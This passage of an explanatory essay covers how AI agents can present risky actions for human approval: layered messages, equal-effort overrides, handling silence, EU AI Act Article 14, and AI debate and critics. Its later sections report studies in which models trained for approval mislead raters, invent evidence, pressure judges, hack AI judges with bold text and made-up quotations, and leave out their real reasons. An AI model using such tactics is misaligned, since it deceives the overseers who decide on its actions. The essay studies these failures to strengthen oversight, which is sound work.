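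Many of those overrides were sensible, because the software often warns about risks that the doctor already knows and has accepted. But doctors also seem to override alerts they should follow. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that doctors in outpatient clinics overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts about equally often (77% and 78%). When reviewers checked samples of these overrides, they judged 92% of the allergy ones appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones.

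Overriding an alert is much like approving an agent's command, because in each case one click ends the interruption and lets people finish what they were doing. If a message made Deny the quickest way back to work, people would probably often deny commands without thinking.

The remedy in both settings is to interrupt people less often and with better reason. An agent that wants to delete forty archives for the same purpose should ask once and list any archive that differs from the rest, because people would not check each of forty separate prompts.

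### A short first layer

The message also takes attention to read. By now the storage message could contain a case against deletion, a probability with its source, a reversal condition and a table of five options. A reader with a minute to spare may read none of it. The usual solution is to put a few sentences on the first screen and the rest behind a link or button.

This works only if readers can decide safely without opening the second layer, because many won't. Most people in Kim's experiment never clicked on a link. The first layer therefore has to include anything that could change the decision:

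- whether the company can undo the action
- the key uncertainty, and who can resolve it
- at least one live alternative
- the deadline, and what the agent will do if nobody replies

A first layer for the storage message, in a version that shows the recommendation immediately, might read:

> The disk will fill in about nine hours, and orders will then stop. I recommend deleting log archives to make room.
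>
> **We can't undo the deletion, and I don't know whether a lawsuit requires us to keep the archives.** The legal team can tell you. If we have to keep them, I recommend renting storage for $6,000 instead.
>
> I won't delete anything without a reply. If I hear nothing, I will rent the storage when two hours are left.

The list of files, the source of the 1% estimate and the reason for ruling out compression can go in the second layer, because most readers can choose sensibly without them. A reader who wants to challenge the agent's reasoning does need them, so the link should describe what it opens. Someone worried about a legal hold will find the right section more easily from a link labelled "Why I think a legal hold is unlikely" than from one labelled "More details".

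There is little direct evidence about where to divide an escalation message, but a company could test its own messages by showing some employees only the first layer and others the complete message, then comparing their choices. If the two groups choose differently, something in the second layer belongs in the first.

### The steps to approve and to overrule

Approving a typical request takes one click. Overruling it can mean explaining the choice to the agent and perhaps to colleagues, even when the message lists alternatives. A reader with real doubts may therefore decide that raising them isn't worth the trouble.

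A fairer design takes the same number of steps for every option. The reader would pick "Delete the archives", "Rent extra storage" or "Ask the lawyers first" from one list, and the agent would carry out that choice. Overruling the agent would then mean picking a different option. But if the agent can't draft the question to the lawyers, asking them still takes more work than deletion, even though both options are on the same list.

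Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) report in *Think Before You Accept* that making people click more often does not make them more careful. University students wrote short proposals for analysing data and received eight suggested revisions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. One group could accept all eight at once, and 32% did. Another group had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and 31% still accepted all eight.

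A third group also had to write a brief reason for each decision, and only 16% accepted every suggestion. The main comparison is between this group and the one that decided on each suggestion without giving reasons, which together had 129 students. The d′ values come from applying the earlier formula to the published averages.

| What students had to do | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | d′ |
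|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each one | 65% | 81% | 0.49 |
| Accept or reject each one and give a reason | 41% | 86% | 1.31 |

This is a large improvement in telling right advice from wrong. Most of the designs in earlier sections that made people reject more wrong advice also made them reject more right advice, but these students accepted at least as many right suggestions as before. However, among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons took a median of about five minutes over the eight decisions, while those who didn't took about two.

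Tao and colleagues can't tell whether giving reasons helped students or whether the extra time spent on them did. Asking for a reason may also hint that something is wrong, although a general hint should have made students more suspicious of the sound suggestions too. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a useful agent would produce, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of mostly good advice.

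Many of the reasons were also shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions because they were "worth adding", and some pasted "Not really necessary" under every flawed suggestion they rejected. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. More of them rejected it because it didn't suit their argument, and that reasoning would not have protected them from an invented theory that suited it.

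A more specific question might help. A reviewer can answer "Why are you approving this?" with "It's reasonable", but would find it hard to answer "What did the legal team say about these archives?" without having asked them. Tao and colleagues similarly recommend using prompts to tell people what to examine and what evidence to look for.

The requirement should also apply to every choice, as it did in this experiment. Many forms ask for a reason only from people who reject the recommendation. This makes overruling more work than approving and suggests that only overruling needs a defence, although the agent does need to know what to do instead. For a permanent action, it would make more sense to ask only those who approve.

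### Noticing an error without changing the outcome

A reader can notice a mistake without changing the outcome. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored the videos without help. They then saw an AI's scores and comments, stated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original on a five-point scale. They told the experts to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them, but did not mention the planted errors.

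The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They disagreed with 55% of errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. Yet they revised their own scores only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21% of the time) than after seeing a correct score (17%).

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But the experts had already given their own scores, so those who saw that the AI was wrong may have had good reason to leave their scores alone. The study therefore doesn't show that people notice errors and then approve them anyway.

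The experts gave their own scores first, and those scores stood unless they changed them, so ignoring a bad suggestion took no effort. In most escalation messages, the agent's proposal is the only one. A reader who thinks "that seems odd" has to turn that doubt into a decision, and may press Approve because it is too vague to defend.

The reply options could let the reader express such doubts with a choice like "I'm not sure, please hold this". In the storage example, choosing it would stop the deletion, send the question to the legal team and tell the reader how much time was left. Dong and colleagues also suggest using disagreement as a signal that a case needs further review. The agent shouldn't require a detailed objection first, because the reader may not have one yet.

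### Who gets the blame

Overruling the AI also exposes the reader to blame. If orders stop because the reader refused to delete the archives, everyone will know by morning, and the AI's contrary advice will be on record. If the reader approves the deletion and the archives turn out to be evidence, the problem may take months to surface, and the reader can point to the AI's recommendation. A cautious employee could approve the deletion just to avoid blame.

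The reader may still get the blame for approving. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. An employee who approved a one-line prompt that left out a lawsuit would be in that position.

The experiments in this section can't show how much fear of blame matters, because Tao's students were anonymous and ungraded, and nobody in Buçinca's experiment risked losing a night's orders by disagreeing about a meal. As a precaution, a company can still save the exact message the reader saw, so that later reviewers judge the decision by what the reader could have known. It can also state in writing that anyone may hold a permanent action while they check a specific doubt, so that the company is responsible for the delay rather than whoever was on duty.

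### What happens if nobody replies

The person on duty may be asleep, or may have seen the message and put off answering. If the agent treats silence as approval, it will delete the archives without anyone having considered the lawsuit. If it treats silence as refusal and does nothing else, the disk will fill, again without anyone having made a decision.

On the earlier figures, deletion has a lower expected cost than renting storage ($4,000 against $6,000), but this comparison depends on a shaky estimate of the chance of a legal hold. Spending an extra $2,000 to avoid that risk while nobody is watching seems reasonable.

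The agent should first try someone else:

> If you haven't replied when three hours are left, I will phone the head of operations. If neither of you has replied when two hours are left, I will rent extra storage for $6,000. I will not delete the archives unless someone tells me to.

Renting takes about an hour, so this leaves an hour to spare. The company has to authorise the spending beforehand, or the agent will just send another request that nobody answers. If no option is both affordable and reversible, the agent should do whatever gains the most time. Here it would pause some logging, which gives people about four more hours to reply.

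### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon impose some of these requirements on high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override an output "in any particular situation", decide not to use the system, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

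Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness may not help much. Tao's students had a note on their screens that AI content can include mistakes, but they still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons. The article also doesn't specify how easy overriding has to be. A system with one click to approve and a long form to overrule might satisfy the wording on overrides, though a regulator could object that people can't oversee it "effectively", as the article also requires.

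The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, so one person's doubt is enough to prevent action. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

As of December 2026, Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet apply. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 14 is in Section 2. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December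 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Companies also have little official guidance on what counts as adequate oversight. Systems that follow harmonised European standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but by October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. The agent in the storage example, which clears disk space for a shop, is probably not high-risk under the Act in any case, so the company would have to set its own rules for how the agent handles replies and silence.

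## Having a second AI argue the other side

So far, the agent that recommends deleting the archives has also written the case against doing so. If it chose the archives by age and size without taking lawsuits into account, it will probably leave lawsuits out of its objection too. A second AI could write the objection instead, after reading the recommendation and the files it was based on.

The second AI may also argue the other side better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models are more persuasive when they defend a position they already hold, although the judge in that study was another AI. An agent that favours deletion may therefore make a weak case against it. A second AI that reviews the decision afresh and disagrees would be defending its own view. This is closer to the sincere dissent in Nemeth's experiments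 than to playing devil's advocate.

The second AI can be a copy of the first, and many of the experiments below used copies. But copies may share blind spots, so a different model is probably safer, and one that can open different records would be safer still.

### The debate game

Most research on opposing AIs goes back to *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who wanted a way for people to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Their game has these steps:

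1. Two AIs see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true, useful information.
4. One AI wins and the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have known any of this, and might have changed their mind after every statement.

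The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI trying to win does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting, not as a general law.

They explain why an opponent helps with an analogy from the theory of computation. Replace the human with a simple procedure H, which can check a statement but can't find the answer alone. If the first AI gives the answer x to a question q, and its opponent can make any reply y, the first AI can be sure of winning only if

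$$\exists x\, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

At least one answer has to hold up against every possible reply. With more turns, the same simple judge can settle much harder questions, because the debaters can narrow a large disagreement down to a small one.

Suppose an agent claims that exactly 212 of 1,024 archives contain customer records, which is too many for the reader to open. The opponent asks for a separate count for each half and points to a half where the count is wrong. They split that half again, and after ten splits they disagree about a single archive, which the reader can open. (The original paper makes the same point by counting prime numbers.)

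The 2018 paper's only experiment used an image classifier as the judge and showed it just six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debates were meant to train an AI, which could then answer questions without a debate. An escalation message would instead use debate to help one reader make one decision, so evidence about how well people judge debates matters more here than the theory.

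### Consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. An ordinary escalation message is therefore a short consultancy, with the person who receives it as the judge.

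Most of the experiments make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate an untrustworthy adviser, whereas a real agent chooses its own recommendation and is usually right. Consultancy therefore looks worse in the experiments than it would in a company whose agent is right nine times in ten.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), people judged debates about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, had the full story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single debater argued for one answer. Debates were also about a third shorter.

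When consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent would have had a reason to quote it.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, partly because GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and argued badly for wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the most persuasive one.

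| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters and human judges | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a consultant arguing unopposed was more persuasive. A company that revises its agent's messages to be more convincing, with nobody arguing the other side, could therefore be making them worse.

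*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and science questions, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

They also tested a version much closer to an escalation message, in which the consultant chose its own answer. The judge was about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge did slightly worse on right answers and much better on wrong ones.

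### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike the judges in the story experiments, who had no views about the stories, the person on duty may well have a view about old logs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, who judged factual claims about it with help from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

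Across their published subgroups combined, judges were right 84% of the time when the single adviser (the consultant) was right and only 37% when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.67. For debate, d′ is about 1.05 if one side chosen at random counts as the recommendation, so debate did improve judges' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Whether a company would benefit from debate depends on how often its agent is wrong. Readers rejected about 33 more of every 100 wrong answers with debate than with consultancy, but also about 14 more of every 100 right ones. If both mistakes were equally harmful and these rates held elsewhere, debate would be better only when the agent was wrong more than about 30% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer were ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold would be about 4%. The debates in this experiment didn't include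 a recommendation, so these figures exclude any benefit from knowing which side a usually reliable agent favours.

The largest recent test with people used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person answered one two-choice question, read a debate with three short turns per side, and answered again.

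With debate, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The result is encouraging but modest. The debate group started below chance, and because it had only about 90 people, the margin of error around 57.6% still includes 50%. The final gap between debate and consultancy could also be luck.

People who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. In a larger pool of readers, 61% were right overall, but 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion among them did not improve accuracy. For an action that can't be undone, a company could have two or three people read the exchange separately before they discuss it.

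Replacing the human reader with a cheaper AI looks less promising. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

The human judges in these studies did not know that one side was usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people who were told that an AI was correct most of the time. The questions covered law, medicine and an invented language, and were chosen so that the AI was right on three out of four. Everyone could question the AI, and half first read its arguments for both answers. The people who read both arguments reached a final accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. Reading both arguments gave no significant overall benefit, but it was associated with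 higher accuracy when the AI was wrong. Two-sided explanations show the same pattern, which suggests that debate's advantage shrinks when the adviser is usually right.

### Arguments too tangled to check

A dishonest debater could hide a mistake somewhere in an argument of a hundred plausible steps. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake, so the judge sees a detailed argument and no specific rebuttal. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

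Arguing honestly can also take a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory of debate let the honest side use an exponential number of steps, which is unworkable for large problems. They designed games in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

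*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses tangled arguments. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that some of those probabilities are too high or too low, and the game continues with one of the smaller claims. The estimator can win without finding the broken step, as long as its probabilities are sound.

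Suppose the estimator thinks each of the hundred steps is 99% likely to hold. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so it can reject the conclusion while accepting that every step looks good. The weakness is that small changes matter. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%. The proof that honesty wins therefore requires arguments whose conclusions do not depend on such tiny differences, and it is a mathematical result, not an experiment with people.

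An escalation message can use this idea without the mathematics. The second AI should be free to write, "This plan depends on twelve assumptions, and I could check only four of them." If the action can't be undone, the unchecked assumptions are a good reason to wait, even if nobody has found a mistake.

### Style and bluffing

A debater's writing style can also influence judges. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and attributed 8% of the mistakes partly to rhetoric and style. Judges more often missed a clear argument from the honest side (38%) or followed a false intuition that the dishonest side had encouraged (29%).

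AI judges are easier to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations, falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question, and put its claims in bold or capitals.

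A company can give both AIs the same word limit, remove bold type and all-caps from their arguments, and have software confirm that each quotation appears in the cited file. These simple precautions won't catch a calm, well-written falsehood about something nobody can look up.

### Evidence the judge cannot see

The best results for debate come from experiments in which debaters could quote a story that the judge couldn't see. The opponent may have helped only by finding better quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story.

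When people can read the source themselves, the benefit may disappear. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found that showing people one argument for each answer did not help. They added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges who had up to five minutes with the story and some relevant extracts were right 75% of the time without arguments and 72% with both rounds, a difference that was not significant.

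This objection matters less for escalation messages than for debate as a way to train very capable AIs. The person on duty usually hasn't read the logs, file lists and support tickets that the agent has, so a second AI would be useful even if it only found the right quotation. In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges also improved even though the debaters had no text hidden from the judges.

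The storage example has a different problem, because neither AI can open the legal team's list. Irving and colleagues warn that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Similarly, two AIs could argue at length about whether a lawsuit covers the archives without bringing the reader closer to the answer. Giving the second AI permission to search the list, or having it tell the reader whom to ask, would be far more useful.

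### Critics that check the recommendation once

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work but doesn't defend a rival answer over several rounds. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model's written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes critic models trained to review computer code. Reviewers preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The critics also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they reported some bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, which is a good reason to give criticism to a person instead of letting it block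 actions automatically.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether the later rounds of a debate are worth having. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct.

With three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about as many right solutions as before, so it had become better at telling the two apart. Adding rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict with or without them 94–99% of the time.

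The other two combinations showed no benefit. Their critics were no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking for themselves. In one combination, among the cases judges got right, they had checked the solution in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. People might do the same, so a critic should point to something the reader can open instead of just giving a verdict.

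The critic in this experiment was free to agree, which makes its objections more informative. Suppose 10% of an agent's recommendations are wrong. If a critic objects to every one, its objection tells the reader nothing, and the chance of an error is still 10%. If it objects to 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, the chance that a recommendation is wrong, given an objection, is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = 40\%$$

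When this critic agrees, the chance that the agent is wrong falls to about 5%. These rates are invented. A copy of the agent that shares its blind spots would agree with more of its mistakes, so agreement would be less reassuring.

### Second opinions

An option that takes even less work is to show what another AI or a colleague would choose, without an argument for it. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu et al., 2024) tested this by showing people a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation. Second opinions reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance. How often the second opinion agreed with the AI affected people's reliance, but whether they thought it came from a person or another AI made no significant difference.

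For the storage decision, adding "A second AI would keep the archives" is therefore likely to make the reader overrule more often without helping them judge whether they should. A reason would help more, especially if it includes a new fact. Labelling the second opinion as a colleague's would be dishonest if an AI wrote it, and this experiment suggests the company would gain little by doing so.

### The storage message as a one-round exchange

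Suppose the second AI can search the company's support tickets, which the first agent never opened. The argument in the escalation message could be this short:

> **First AI:** I recommend deleting the log archives tonight to free enough space to keep orders running. I chose the archives by age and size.
>
> **Second AI:** I disagree. The archives include the order logs for March, when 14 customers complained about cancelled orders. One of them mentioned a lawyer (open the complaint). Neither of us can see the legal team's list of records to keep, so I suggest asking them before you approve the deletion.

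The reader learns something the first agent didn't know, can check it with one click, and sees which question remains open. If the second AI had found nothing, it would say so in one sentence.

If the exchange ends with the second AI's objection, the first AI can't correct a mistake or challenge a bluff. For example, the March logs in these archives might be duplicates, with the originals safe in another system. The reader would then overrule a sound recommendation because the objection went unanswered. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a rebuttal turn made the weakened judge more reliable but gave no advantage with the normal judge.

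A single round also can't narrow a large claim to one checkable fact, as ten rounds could with the 1,024 archives. And readers may decide too soon. Michael and colleagues examined debates that judges got wrong, and in a third of them the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides.

Other evidence suggests that the loss is often small. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that AI judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions during a debate did not make them more accurate. Most of this evidence comes from AI judges or questions about stories, so it doesn't settle how many rounds a person needs for a decision like this one.

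A sensible compromise is to let the first AI add a one-line rebuttal with its source, such as a link to the original March logs. The two AIs could also argue for longer before the message goes out, with little extra effort for the reader. But the company shouldn't require them to agree. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of one model to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels that had started with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer during discussion. If one AI concedes without new evidence, the reader should still see the original disagreement.

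## Training and checking the AI that writes the message

A company can tell its agent to include an objection, a key uncertainty and viable alternatives, but the agent can include all of these and still mislead the reader. Whether it does depends partly on what its developer rewarded during training. Rewarding messages that people approve is tempting because approvals are easy to count and seem to show that the agent is useful.

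### Rewarding approval or good decisions

In the first section's example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong. Readers approved 96.8% of recommendations with message A and 93.3% with message C, but they made more correct decisions with message C (913, compared with 896). Rewarding the AI for approval would therefore favor the worse message.

As before, let H be the share of wrong recommendations that readers overrule, and F the share of right ones. The average reward per message is then

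$$R_{\text{approval}} = 0.9(1-F) + 0.1(1-H)$$

$$R_{\text{decision}} = 0.9(1-F) + 0.1H$$

Under either reward, the AI earns the first term when readers accept right recommendations. Through the second term, the AI gains under the approval reward when the reader accepts a wrong recommendation, but under the decision reward when the reader rejects one.

| Message | Approval reward | Decision reward | Decision reward, ten to one |
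|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.968 | 0.896 | −0.878 |
| C | 0.933 | 0.913 | −0.627 |
| One that everybody approves | 1.000 | 0.900 | −1.000 |

The last row shows a weakness in the simple decision reward. A message that persuaded everybody to approve everything would score higher than message A, so training might settle on it if no message as good as C ever turned up. The reward in the last column avoids this by setting penalties in the earlier ten-to-one ratio. For permanent actions, the developer should include the stakes in the reward.

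An AI can also win approvals honestly, by making better recommendations, but more persuasive wording may be easier to find than a better plan. According to Lumbroso, an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts has learned about the supervisor rather than the task.

The decision reward is harder to use because somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong. The developer could get this information in several ways:

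- **Known outcomes:** The AI writes messages about old cases, such as archives that the legal team has already checked.
- **Planted errors:** The developer has the AI write up recommendations known to be wrong, although the AI might learn to recognise these cases.
- **Delayed results:** The company waits to see how each decision turns out, if it can find out at all.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

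*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of rewarding a model for human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People grade or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly.

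The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried two versions of the second model, one based on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

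| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, scored on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed every test the students wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed.

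In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code. It had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the model that scored the answers never saw the passages. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy in the one setting they retested rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but think Wen and colleagues overestimated the effect.

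The criticism is persuasive, so the original figures are a poor guide to ordinary training. But the flawed set-up resembles the storage decision, because neither the agent nor the reader can open the legal team's list, just as neither model had the whole passage. When nobody involved can find the truth, training on approval can still make the message sound more convincing.

A more recent experiment gave clearer evidence of what a model invents. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had two small models act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another AI. The only substantial reward was for raising the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt.

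Training increased the average shift in a sceptical juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". They invented more claims in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

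The experiment also suggests which remedies last. Explaining to the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. The models sometimes used a tactic just after identifying it as forbidden in their written reasoning. Training them to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at spotting such claims but hardly changed their tactics. Penalising each unacceptable tactic worked better. It cut the number of these tactics by more than half, although the models became less persuasive than they did without the penalty.

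These were small models, and AIs acted as the juror and identified the bad tactics, so the amounts may be different when people read messages from a stronger agent. Still, a company shouldn't expect an instruction such as "give a balanced account" to remain effective if it keeps training the agent to win approvals.

### Waiting for the result before rating the message

If the problem is that people rate advice before they know how it turns out, one solution is to show them the result first. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. Shoppers could not see the products' features and had to ask the assistant about them. One version trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. An AI supplied both sets of training ratings.

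The researchers then had 200 people use the assistants. They scored usefulness as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price.

| Assistant trained on | Rating at once (out of 5) | Rating after the result | Usefulness | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

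People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, but on average, those who used the one trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, that assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, while the other correctly said that none did.

The simulation helps because its result doesn't depend on how the assistant described the product. Someone who rates the advice before seeing the result has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and a flattering description makes that guess more optimistic. Once the rater knows the result, the assistant can't get a better rating by raising false hopes.

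For the storage message, the developer could show a simulated reader what happened a month after the decision, then ask for a rating. In some simulations, the lawyers would need the deleted archives. The company should base the frequency of those cases on its own records, because a simulation in which nobody needs old logs would reward careless approvals. This is the most promising training method here, although the experiment didn't test decisions about whether to overrule an agent.

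### Reasons that the AI leaves out

Even a message that leads to good decisions may not give the agent's real reasons. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning faithful if it includes the factors that influenced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such reasoning is often unfaithful. When they added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured, the models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers.

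In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study that tested this in models trained to reason at length. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

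Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged some influences less often than others, mentioning a user's suggested answer in only 53.9% of the cases where it had swayed them.

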